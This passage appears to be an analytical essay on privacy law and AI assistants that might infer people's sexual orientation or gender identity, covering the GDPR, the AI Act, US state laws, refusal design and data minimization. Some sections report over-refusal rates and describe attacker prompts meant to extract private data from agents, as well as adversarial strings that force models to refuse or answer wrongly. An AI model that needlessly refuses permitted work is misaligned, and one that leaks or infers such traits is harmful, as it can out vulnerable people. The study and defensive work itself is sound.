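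The law's limits therefore don't depend on how accurate a method is. The AI Act bans the face classifier's method but not the one based on Facebook likes, even though the likes model was more accurate for men than the face classifier was with a single picture. There are reasons to treat faces differently, since people can't easily hide them and a camera can scan a crowd of people who have never used the service. But for someone whose assistant reads their mail, inferences from what they write and do matter more than inferences from their face, and the ban doesn't cover them.

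Photographs are harder to classify. If Sam's assistant concludes that he and Ben are a couple because a picture shows them kissing, it is interpreting the scene without measuring their faces. Grouping two years of photos by whose face is in them does use biometric data. Even then, the assistant is doing so to find photos, and the ban is aimed at systems whose purpose is to categorize people.

The ban does not list gender identity. A system that claimed to recognise transgender people by their faces would probably count as "high-risk" instead, because the AI Act puts systems that infer protected characteristics from biometric data in that class. Its maker would have to document and test it but could still sell it, as long as the GDPR allowed the processing.

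### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute. That would have reversed C-184/20, so a partner's name would no longer have been enough to bring data under Article 9. The Commission dropped the change before it published the package.

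The published proposal contained a narrower definition of personal data, under which information that could identify someone would not always count as personal. Member states opposed this from February 2026. By March their draft had dropped the narrower definition and several other proposed changes to the core of the GDPR, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October.

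A proposed exception to Article 9 for AI has lasted longer. The Commission's version would cover special-category data that remain in an AI system or its training data even though the developer tried to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the data from appearing in the system's outputs or reaching other people.

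Under that condition, the exception would help a developer whose training data happened to contain posts about people's sexual orientation. It would not clearly help the provider of a personal agent that infers Sam's orientation in order to suggest a guesthouse, because the suggestion is an output.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position also lets developers use sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. Latvia had objected in March to an exception for a single technology, warning in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that it would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and could fragment the law. The German news site netzpolitik.org was blunter, titling Rudl's 2026 article *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection").

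The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiations only once Parliament has its own position, which it did not yet have in late October. Netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on 17 November. Companies therefore have to follow Article 9 as the CJEU interpreted it in 2022.

The part of the package that amends the AI Act has moved faster. Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026, after failing to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This part includes a rule on using sensitive data to correct bias. A developer cannot easily check whether an assistant gives gay users worse answers without knowing which users are gay. The original AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process special-category data to check for bias, but only when it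 is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

The Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* confirms that the May agreement would permit some processing of special-category data. The permission is useful, but it gives a company a reason to hold a list of gay users. The original condition forbids a developer to use real users' data if it can run the same check with invented users.

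### American states and the United Kingdom

American rules come mostly from the states. California's privacy law counts sexual orientation as sensitive and treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see the inferences it has made about them. Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics about them. The CJEU refused to distinguish between information used this way and information that isn't.

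Colorado has detailed rules for what it calls sensitive data inferences. One of its examples is web browsing data that indicate someone's sexual orientation. A business generally needs consent to make such an inference. For people over 13, it can skip consent only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and it deletes the inference within 24 hours, shares it with nobody and uses it for no other purpose. An agent booking a room for Sam and Ben could follow this rule by noticing that they are a couple and keeping no record of it.

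Neither state lists transgender status. Oregon, Delaware, New Jersey and Maryland do, and their nearly identical wording also covers nonbinary people. Maryland's law is the strictest. It bars companies from collecting or processing sensitive data unless this is strictly necessary for a service requested by the person the data describe, and Ben has not requested anything from Sam's assistant.

Most of these state laws protect people as consumers but not as employees, so Alex's messages to Sam about covering shifts would fall outside them. California's law also protects employees.

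The United Kingdom kept Article 9 and its list of special categories after leaving the EU. It also has a criminal law on gender history, section 22 of the Gender Recognition Act 2004. Anyone who learns in an official capacity that a person has applied for a certificate legally recognising their gender, or learns a certificate holder's previous gender, commits an offence by disclosing it, unless an exception applies. "Official capacity" covers employers, their staff and people conducting business.

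If Alex had a certificate and Sam had learned of it through work, Sam could commit an offence by telling the team. But most transgender people in Britain have no certificate, and it is not an offence to reveal someone's previous gender without knowing or believing that they have one. The section does not cover a wrong guess.

| Law | Sexual orientation | Transgender status | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
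| GDPR, Article 9 | Listed | Not listed, but health data may reveal it | Covered, even if unintended or wrong |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Listed | Not listed | Covered only if drawn from biometric data |
| California | Listed | Not listed | Covered, but the right to limit use depends on purpose |
| Colorado | Listed | Not listed | Covered by separate rules on consent and deletion |
| Oregon and Maryland | Listed | Listed | Covered if the data reveal the attribute |
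| UK Gender Recognition Act, section 22 | Not covered | Covered for people who have applied for a certificate | Wrong guesses not covered |

### Who answers for Sam's assistant

Suppose Sam lives in the EU. The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so Sam can keep Ben's messages, sort photos of friends and share a calendar with his mother without a legal basis. If sharing the calendar outs Ben, Ben may have a complaint against Sam, but probably not under the GDPR.

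The exemption is narrow. In 2003 the CJEU denied it to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page and mentioned that one of them had injured a foot. The Court also held that the reference to the injury was health data. The exemption doesn't cover a note about Alex that Sam's assistant drafts for the team, because the assistant is doing Sam's job, and Sam's employer may be legally responsible for the note.

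The exemption does not protect the assistant's provider either. The GDPR's introduction states that the law applies to companies that "provide the means" for other people's personal or household activities. The company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

A provider could plausibly argue that it only carries out Sam's instructions when it looks up a flight time. The argument is weaker when the provider decides what the assistant remembers, how long it keeps an inference and whether to train models on it, because Sam did not make those decisions and may not know about them. The argument also gets weaker as agents act more independently. A user who asks for weekend ideas, for example, has not told the agent to look through two years of photos.

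A company can be responsible for sensitive claims its users make about people who have never used its service. In the Russmedia case, decided in December 2025, an unknown user of an online marketplace had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The CJEU held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. It required the marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The judgment doesn't settle what the provider of an AI assistant must do, because an assistant's memory is not a public website.

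If the provider is a controller, it needs an exception to Article 9 for each person concerned. Sam can give explicit consent if the provider asks him clearly and does not make the whole service depend on it. Ben and Alex have not consented or made this information public, and the remaining exceptions do not apply. Read strictly, Article 9 forbids the provider from inferring and storing Ben's sexual orientation, even though Sam would like the assistant to know that Ben is his boyfriend.

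The same strict reading would make it hard to run any email service, since people write to each other about other people. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by extending its approach to search engines. But a provider that stores the Lisbon confirmation because Sam received it, as any email service must, is in a much stronger position than one that adds "Ben is gay" to a profile when it could book the room without the profile.

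Ben and Alex also have rights against a controller, including the right to see the data it holds about them. In principle, the provider should also tell them that it obtained their data from Sam, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But Alex is unlikely to ask a company they have never dealt with about a colleague's assistant. And if the provider did write to Ben, anyone who opened the letter could learn that Ben appears in Sam's private mail.

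## Refusing to answer, and what a refusal gives away

Data protection law restricts what a provider may do with information about Ben and Alex, but it does not settle how an assistant should reply when somebody asks whether Alex is gay. The simplest rule is to refuse any request to state or guess a sensitive attribute. Developers can write that rule in one sentence and test it by asking the agent such questions. But an agent that refuses only some of the time can reveal the attribute through its refusals. Refusing too often also makes the agent little use to gay and transgender people.

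### Published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, forbids the assistant to answer "requests for private or sensitive information about people", even when the information is somewhere online. Neither users nor developers who build on the model can switch this rule off. What counts as private or sensitive depends partly on context. OpenAI's examples concern phone numbers, home addresses and credit cards, not sexual orientation or gender identity. This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning privacy. The *Model Spec* is a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its released models do not yet fully meet.

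OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could listen and speak, divides guesses about a speaker into two kinds. An "ungrounded inference" is one that nobody could make from the audio alone, such as a guess about gender identity, "sexual preference", religious beliefs or intelligence. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers what a voice might plausibly reveal, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge when asked about accents, with replies such as "they sound like they have a British accent".

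An early version of GPT-4o behaved correctly in 60% of test cases, and the released version in 84%. Guessing a speaker's religion or sexual orientation and needlessly refusing to describe an accent both counted as failures, so the remaining 16% may include some of each.

OpenAI has published better figures since then, though for different tests. In its report on the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) used pictures of people to score ungrounded inference separately. The o3 model refused 99% of ordinary requests and 92% of those designed to get round the refusal, compared with 95% and 81% for the smaller o4-mini. The sample questions were which person looked more dangerous and what job a woman had. On a broader set of difficult requests involving personal data, GPT-5's score rose from 0.876 to 0.908 between August and October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Testers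 also challenged a newer pair of voice models on identifying sensitive traits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). None of these figures covers sexual orientation or gender identity separately, so we can't tell from them how often a current model would refuse to guess either one.

Anthropic's published rules are mostly for its customers. The *Usage Policy* forbids using Anthropic's models in systems that sort people by biometric data to infer their "sex life or sexual orientation". Its list of attributes closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act, which also leaves out gender identity. The policy also forbids unmasking pseudonymous people in order to harass, surveil or harm them. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* goes further by forbidding the use of agents to build profiles of people based on their "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal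 circumstances". Google, as described earlier, tries to stop Gemini from volunteering assumptions about sensitive data but lets it discuss such data when the user asks.

Suppose Sam's mother picks up his unlocked phone and asks the assistant whether he is gay. OpenAI's rule, read literally, forbids an answer, although the assistant would probably assume she was Sam. Google's rule allows an answer. Anthropic's rules for customers barely apply, because a single question is not a biometric system and is hardly a profile.

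### Good evidence is not a reason to answer

Under the 2024 rule for GPT-4o, the model should not guess a speaker's sexual orientation, because a voice cannot establish it and a wrong guess may reinforce a stereotype. Concern about accuracy is a much weaker reason to refuse when an agent reads mail. If Sam calls Ben his boyfriend in a message, the inference is well grounded, and an agent that applied the rule for accents would give a hedged answer: "Based on his messages, Sam seems to be in a relationship with a man."

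A hedged answer is more honest about its uncertainty, but it would still out Sam to his mother. Better evidence makes the disclosure worse because it gives her more reason to believe it. For an agent with access to a mailbox, the argument for refusing has to be based on who is asking and what the answer could do to Sam. The privacy rule in the Model Spec is better suited to this because it applies to sensitive information whether or not the agent could infer it correctly.

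### When the user supplies the evidence

Suppose a colleague pastes twenty of Alex's messages into a chat and asks whether Alex is gay. The Model Spec makes an exception for material that the user provides directly, which the assistant should translate, summarise or classify even if the result would otherwise break the rules on sensitive content. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the material gains little from another version of it. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, and OpenAI treats a refusal as the wrong response.

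The exception does not cover "Is Alex gay?", even if the question is read as a request to classify text, because the assistant may output only what it draws from the user's own material, without adding new sensitive content. Unlike the alumni's phone numbers, which are in the directory, Alex's sexual orientation is not in the messages about clinic appointments and shift cover, so an answer would be the agent's own addition. OpenAI's reasoning does not fit this case either, because the colleague has the messages but not the conclusion that would spread round the office.

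If Alex had written "I'm gay" in the fourth message, the colleague could find that line by reading, and an agent that pointed to it would add almost nothing. The agent can therefore report what the pasted text states and decline to guess beyond it. If the text doesn't mention Alex's orientation, the agent can say, "Alex doesn't mention it in these messages, and I don't guess people's sexual orientation." The reply must depend only on the pasted text, so an agent that knows from somewhere else that Alex has a husband should still give the same reply.

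This works for one person's messages but not for large collections. Someone could paste in 5,000 forum comments and ask for the names of everyone who says they are gay. Each entry would only repeat a public statement, but the list would save police in a country hostile to gay people weeks of reading. OpenAI relies mainly on measures outside the model, such as monitoring accounts and blocking particular requests, to deal with misuse of this exception. Anthropic's ban on profiles based on protected attributes would directly prohibit the list.

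### How a refusal answers the question

When asked whether someone is gay, an agent might say "no" if the evidence suggests that the person is straight, and otherwise refuse to answer. Its users will soon work out what its refusals mean, though a developer who checked only its answers might think it safe because it never calls anyone gay.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are gay, and the agent, whose evidence is imperfect, refuses to answer for 80% of the gay people and 10% of the others. It then refuses for 40 gay people and 95 others, so a refusal raises the probability that someone is gay from 5% to about 30% (40 of 135). The refusal has a likelihood ratio of 8 (80% ÷ 10%), twice that of the earlier test that was right 80% of the time.

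Someone who already suspects the truth learns more from the same refusal. Sam's mother may think there is a 50% chance that he and Ben are a couple. If she knows how the agent behaves, the refusal raises her estimate to 89%.

The table shows that a more accurate agent leaks more, even though it refuses less often when there is nothing to protect. Throughout the table, the base rate is 5% and the agent refuses for 80% of gay people.

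| How often it refuses for others | Chance the person is gay after a refusal | Chance after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 5% | 5% |

A developer could easily arrive at the top row by trying to make the agent more helpful. Refusing to say whether a straight man is gay looks like a mistake, because the true answer would not have outed him. If the developer removes those refusals, nearly everyone the agent still refuses to answer about is gay.

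The agent in the bottom row gives nothing away. For a rule to be safe, the agent must be equally likely to refuse whatever the truth is. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the person asking learns nothing from the refusal. This condition applies to everything that person can see, including the wording. An agent might refuse every such question but add the number of an LGBTQ helpline when its evidence suggests that the person is gay. Anyone who compared refusals with and without the number could then infer what the evidence suggested.

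Small differences in refusal rates matter too, because people can ask again and a language model does not always give the same reply. Suppose it refuses 60% of the time if the person is gay and 40% of the time if not, and each new chat is independent. One refusal raises the probability that the person is gay only from 5% to 7%. But thirty refusals in fifty chats, the number to expect if the person is gay, raise it to 75%. Adding some random refusals therefore offers little protection against someone who keeps asking.

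### Deciding without looking at the answer

Database researchers have met the same problem. *Simulatable Auditing* (Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim, 2005) studies systems that answer questions about groups of people but must not reveal any individual's data. Suppose a company's database holds the salaries of Ann, Bob and Carl, which are all different. A user asks for the highest salary and learns that it is £90,000. The user then asks for the higher of Ann's and Bob's. If the answer is again £90,000, the database can give it, because the user won't know which of the two earns that much. If the answer is lower, giving it would show that Carl earns £90,000, so the database refuses. But the user can work out why it refused, and so learns Carl's salary anyway.

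They proposed that the system decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. It may use only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already knows. The user could then predict, or simulate, the decision, so the user would learn nothing from a refusal. The drawback is that the database must refuse the second question even when Ann or Bob is the highest earner and the answer would have been harmless.

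Sam's assistant can base its decision to refuse on the question, who is asking and what that person already has, but it must not base it on Sam's mail. The most reliable approach is to decide before the assistant opens the mailbox. A separate program could read a question from Sam's mother, recognise that it concerns somebody's sexual orientation and send a fixed reply. A model that has already read about the anniversary dinner might refuse equally often for gay and straight sons but still word the refusals differently.

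The wording of a refusal also has to be true in every case. An honest agent could say "I can't tell" only when the evidence was unclear, so people would learn that any other reply meant the evidence was clear. The agent can truthfully say "I don't answer questions about anyone's sexual orientation" whether the emails in the mailbox mention a boyfriend, a girlfriend or neither.

Governments have long used a reply of this kind. In the 1970s a journalist asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and Americans still call this a Glomar response. It protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when there are no records. If the agency said it had no records whenever that was true, any refusal to answer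 would reveal that records existed.

OpenAI has a similar rule for confidential material. When someone probes for it, the assistant should refuse without revealing, confirming or denying anything about the contents. In the main example, the model has instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. "Yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie, so OpenAI wants the model to say "Sorry, I can't help with that." This reply hides the instruction only if a model without the instruction gives the same reply. OpenAI's definition of confidential material includes private content from a user's files and connected accounts, which would cover Sam's mail, but its examples of such refusals concern hidden instructions.

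When people are asked if they are gay, answering "I can neither confirm nor deny it" usually sounds like a yes, because most straight people simply say that they are straight. An agent's refusal may sound the same to someone who does not know that it refuses to answer this question about anyone. If Sam's mother wrongly believes that the assistant refuses mainly when the son is gay, she will conclude that Sam is probably gay. The assistant can help by stating its rule in the reply. She can also test the rule by asking about her brother, who has been married to a woman for thirty years. If the assistant tells her that he is straight, she will not believe the rule when she asks about Sam.

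A related question can give Sam's mother the same information. Suppose she asks what Sam's girlfriend would like for Christmas. Models are supposed to correct users' mistakes, and OpenAI says its August update to the Model Spec clarified how they should handle false premises. The ordinary correction here is that Sam does not have a girlfriend. To keep his secret, the assistant would have to refuse all her questions about his relationships, and do the same when a straight user's mother asks. That mother would get no help choosing a present for her son's real girlfriend unless he had told the assistant that it may discuss his relationship. But if most straight users give that permission, a user's decision not to give it may itself look suspicious. It is safer to keep relationships private from relatives unless the user changes the setting for a particular person.

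The old convention among gay Americans allowed a lie when nothing else would protect the secret. OpenAI accepts that refusing to answer some cleverly constructed questions reveals something, and it permits an untruthful reply as a last resort to protect information that the model's instructions explicitly mark as confidential. But lying about sexual orientation is a poor general policy. If the assistant told every mother that her son was straight, the reply would carry no information, and once mothers realised this, it would work no better than a refusal. Until then, Sam's mother would believe something false about her son, and Sam would have to correct it when he came out.

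### People who are publicly out

The Model Spec allows the assistant to give information about public figures that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". Any reasonable rule needs such an exception. Barney Frank served in the US Congress as an openly gay man for 25 years, and Sarah McBride is its first openly transgender member. Refusing to mention this would withhold information they have shared publicly themselves.

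The exception leaks nothing as long as the agent relies only on public sources. If it says that one senator is openly gay and that it knows of no public statement by another, the user has learned only what a search would have shown. The agent could reveal more if it also told users which senators are straight. Few politicians announce this, so the agent would be guessing from wives and children, and the men it declined to call straight would stand out. An agent can say whom a senator is married to, since that is public. If the user asks about the senator's orientation, it should give the same reply for everyone who has not spoken about it.

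OpenAI's phrase "generally public" doesn't specify who made the information public. Croatia's president outed a minister to journalists, and OpenAI's wording might allow an agent to repeat that, though the minister had announced nothing. The GDPR's exception is narrower, covering only data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and is a better guide for casual questions about a person. Without that limit, anyone who publicly outed a politician would also make it permissible for every agent to repeat the information.

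An agent must still be able to explain the news. If a user asks why Jeffrey Burrill resigned from the US bishops' conference, the agent should explain what The Pillar alleged and where it got its data. The agent doesn't need to add its own conclusion about Burrill's sexual orientation.

OpenAI's rule applies to private people even when the information is online, and with good reason. Suppose a woman came out in a student newspaper in 2016 and now works in Niger, where same-sex relations are a crime. She may have deleted her old posts and told nobody at work. If a colleague asks an agent about her, the agent could produce within seconds an article the colleague would never have looked for. That could put her in danger, while the colleague loses very little if the agent refuses.

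### What too many refusals cost

An agent that refused to discuss sexual orientation or gender identity at all would leak nothing, but it would be useless for many ordinary tasks. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency over a relationship with a man. The agent could not explain the conviction, or the government's apology in 2009, without saying that Turing was gay. It would have just as much trouble reporting the November ruling on Trinidad and Tobago's ban.

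A broad rule would also affect gay people's lives more than straight people's, because few developers think of a man's wife as sensitive information. An agent might name Winston Churchill's wife but decline to say that the composer Benjamin Britten's partner was the tenor Peter Pears. Gabriel Rotello's complaint about the press would then apply to the agent, which would be treating homosexuality as shameful. This objection is stronger here than it was against protecting Sam, because both men are dead and their relationship is well known.

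OpenAI and Anthropic both recognise that an assistant can refuse too often. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people is outdated and harmful, and an assistant that refuses violates the company's rules. In another, the assistant violates them by citing privacy to withhold the phone number of a mayor's office. Anthropic begins the section on refusals in Claude's published instructions by telling Claude that it "can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively".

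Models do refuse harmless requests, though. In 2025, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on harmless requests that touch on dangerous subjects, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. o3 wrongly refused 16% of them and o4-mini 19%. The tests did not measure refusals on gay or transgender subjects.

A result for GPT-4o suggests that developers can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to identify people by their voices but still name the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago". Correct refusals rose from 83% in the early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers rose from 70% to 83%. OpenAI reported the two scores separately. Any test of refusals about sexual orientation should do the same, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusals and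 zero for answers.

To refuse less without leaking more, an agent should refuse fewer kinds of question. It should always refuse to answer "Is my colleague gay?", whoever the colleague is, but answer questions about Turing, the law or a politician's own speeches. It can tell these apart using the question and public sources, without reading anyone's mail. If it answered the first question whenever the truth happened to be harmless, its refusals would again leak information.

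An agent should rarely refuse people's questions about themselves. A man who writes "I'm gay and I don't know how to tell my mother" has already stated his orientation, so the agent has nothing to infer and nobody to out. He may want help with the wording, or with judging whether he could safely stay at home afterwards. If the agent replies that it cannot discuss sexual orientation, he could easily take this as disapproval, and he may have no one else to ask. "Am I gay?" is a harder question. The agent should not answer yes or no based on the user's browsing history, because studies of such evidence don't justify confidence and the user knows better than the agent whom he is attracted to. The agent can still talk through what he has noticed about himself.

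Sam might also ask what in his calendar and shared albums would show his mother that he and Ben are a couple. A rule against every inference about sexual orientation would block this question, even though Sam is asking it to avoid being outed. The assistant should answer and point to the Lisbon entry. However, somebody else could be holding the phone, and a suspicious relative would want the same list. Asking for the passcode before such a search would stop most people who pick up the phone, but not a parent who knows the code.

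## Limiting what the agent infers and remembers

An assistant that refuses to tell Sam's mother whether he is gay may still have "Sam is gay" saved in its memory, where a later task or a security breach could reveal it. Minimization means collecting, inferring and keeping no more personal information than the task needs, so that less can be revealed later.

A developer can limit an assistant's inferences about sexual orientation and gender identity with three increasingly strict rules. Suppose Sam asks the assistant to book a hotel for him and Ben. Under a storage rule, the assistant may conclude that Ben is Sam's boyfriend but must not save that conclusion. A use rule also stops it from acting on the conclusion unless Sam asks, so it would not suggest the guesthouse popular with gay couples. Under a formation rule, it must not draw the conclusion at all.

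### Whether a model can avoid forming an inference

A developer can read what an assistant saves and compare what it does for different users. A rule against inferring a user's sexual orientation or gender identity at all is much harder to enforce, because language models seem to infer users' traits without being asked.

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) looked for representations of users' gender, race and wealth inside four open models. They wrote 2,500 short dialogues in which users stated whether they were male or female, Black or white, and rich or poor. They recorded each model's internal numerical values and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the traits from them. They then applied the same probes to dialogues in which users gave only a name or a job. In Magistral,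 a French model, the probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989. In the three larger models, the probe's gender predictions for users' occupations closely matched the share of women in those occupations, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87.

A probe's high accuracy can't establish that a language model represents the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal numbers of Llama 2, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A program that only counted short sequences of words and letters in the conversation, without a language model, did almost as well (0.92 for gender, compared with the probe's 0.94). High accuracy may therefore show only that the wording contained clues to these traits, though the model may still represent the user.

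A better test is to change the model's internal numbers and see how its output changes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of many thousands of conversations. They compressed a model's internal state at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers and fed these to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave similar answers about the user. When they edited the numbers to indicate a different trait, Llama 3.1 changed its answer 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income made the model's travel suggestions cheaper.

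Such edits may be too imprecise to erase an inference cleanly. On average, 37% of answers about traits the researchers had not targeted also changed. To remove a user's sexual orientation from the model's internal state, a developer would first need to find it there, which amounts to building a detector for gay users. That detector might not work well. Holmov and colleagues followed the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) and trained probes on users who stated a trait outright. In Llama 3.1, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations.

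An agent can also refuse to discuss a trait and still act on clues to it. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined more than 98% of the requests and asked for more context. They also put users' favourite sports into the part of the prompt that holds memories, and had the model choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job. It chose the male job 83% of the time for users who liked sports associated with men, and 63% for users who liked sports associated with women. GPT-5 may have connected the sport directly with the job, without inferring anyone's gender. Either way, the users got stereotyped advice, which a test that only counted refusals would not have detected.

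Nobody can reliably enforce a rule against inferring sexual orientation if the rule covers every association inside a model. For example, an assistant can hardly process "anniversary dinner, Sam and Ben" without linking the two men in some way. A narrower rule is practical. Under it, the developer doesn't ask the model to estimate anyone's orientation, forbids it to write such a conclusion in its working notes, and gives it only the mail the task needs.

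### Whether an inference wrongs anyone

Suppose the assistant correctly concludes that Alex is transgender, then saves nothing and tells nobody. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that this would not violate Alex's right to privacy as long as the assistant had obtained the evidence legitimately. In Mainz's view, anyone who obtains information legitimately "can make any inference she wants based on the information".

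In Mainz's example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys. Smith doesn't know this and would rather Tom didn't either, but it seems odd to accuse Tom of violating Smith's rights by putting two facts together. Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Similarly, if each step towards a conclusion was legitimate, it is hard to see where the wrong occurred. Mainz also relies on a common view among philosophers that merely knowing something about a person violates no right, so any violation must lie in how someone found out.

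Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view. They start with Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up, without telling the people who had written the tweets. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After protests, it took the app offline permanently, nine days after the launch.

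Rumbold and Wilson argue that people can give up a right only on purpose. Someone who posts a tweet has chosen to publish the tweet, but not a conclusion about their mental health that they never foresaw. In another example, an actress called Annabel publishes her DNA to encourage research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher who discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy. Rumbold and Wilson accept that even Sherlock Holmes, meeting Annabel at a party, would infringe her right just by trying to deduce the disorder from her stories.

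They limit this duty. It lapses if you cannot help drawing the conclusion, as when you taste a friend's cooking and realise that he did not spend the summer at cookery school. It applies only when you have reason to think that the person wants the fact kept private, and you may have to consider that they belong to a minority with different norms. Other moral considerations can outweigh the duty.

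Mainz replies that the duty would still demand too much. In Mainz's example, Tim, a data scientist, knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and he can't help applying this to people he meets. If his neighbour Jones wants to keep his politics private, Tim would have to look away when Jones parks, or cover his ears when Jones talks about his truck. Excusing inferences that Tim can't help making doesn't fully solve this, because he could still prevent them by not learning what Jones drives. Mainz also doubts that waiving a right has to be intentional, since on some theories of consent it depends on what people communicate.

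This is a good objection to a duty for neighbours, but it is weaker for software, because a developer can decide in advance which messages an agent opens and what it records. Rumbold and Wilson would excuse an association that the model can't avoid, but not a profile that somebody designed it to compile.

Mainz's principle doesn't clearly justify such a profile either, since it requires legitimate access but doesn't specify what makes access legitimate. Alex told Sam about the clinic so that Sam could cover Alex's shifts. If giving those messages to an assistant broke Alex's confidence, the principle doesn't justify the assistant's conclusions from them. Mainz also accepts that someone who asks for facts in order to draw a conclusion the other person doesn't foresee may have obtained them by deception. This would apply to a provider that requested access to a mailbox to look up flights but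 intended to profile the mailbox's owner.

The disagreement matters most for things Sam knowingly shares with his assistant without realising what they reveal. But the case for a storage rule doesn't depend on who is right, because a saved note can out Sam even if writing it violated nobody's rights.

### Giving the agent less to read

The surest way to prevent an inference is to withhold the evidence. *AirGapAgent* (2024) describes an agent with two parts. The minimizer sees the task and the user's data, and selects the data the task requires. The second part receives only that selection, carries out the task, and talks to outsiders. If Sam wants an airport transfer, the second part would get his flight number and a pick-up address, but no information about the anniversary dinner.

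The researchers tested this on invented users, with attackers who sent messages designed to extract private data. These messages cut an ordinary agent's privacy score by about 50%, while the divided agent scored about 90% on both privacy and usefulness under attack. The remaining 10% matters when one mistake can out someone. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the minimizer removes everything it should, because it is itself a language model. The minimizer also has to read the data, so it can make the inference too. It should therefore keep nothing between tasks and pass on specified details, such as a time or an address, instead of a summary in its own words.

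Another approach is to rewrite text before any model sees it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to do this with short invented comments that each revealed one attribute, such as the writer's age, job or relationship status. Participants first guessed which attributes a model could infer and did only slightly better than chance. Then the researchers named the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it.

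| Who rewrote the comment | Share of rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, replacing details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, replacing details with vaguer words | 12% |

The tool Rescriber finds and removes personal details. Its figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found such details. One comment mentioned travel photographs taken by "my wife". Replacing these words with a placeholder hid that the writer was married, but replacing them with "a family member" did not, because the model inferred that someone who travels with family is probably of an age to be married. Participants mostly paraphrased, which tended to leave the clue in place. In a sample of their rewrites, making the text vaguer or leaving details out worked more often than paraphrasing.

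*Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate defence. One model guesses the attribute and explains its reasoning step by step, while the software identifies the words that a model attends to most. Another model rewrites those parts, and the cycle repeats. The system can also append a string of text, found by trial and error, that makes a model answer "I cannot" when someone asks about the writer. Together, these methods cut the accuracy of open models' guesses from around 50% to below 5%. Finding the string requires access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each next word, so the researchers could use only the rewriting for closed models such as GPT-4o.

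If a model still infers a personal attribute despite a string added to make it refuse, one defense is to search for a string that makes it answer wrongly, such as "male" for a woman. This would be a bad way to hide sexual orientation, because it would make a straight man look gay, and anyone who knew about the trick could reverse the answer. A string that causes refusals would also be a problem if mainly gay people used it, because its presence would reveal their orientation.

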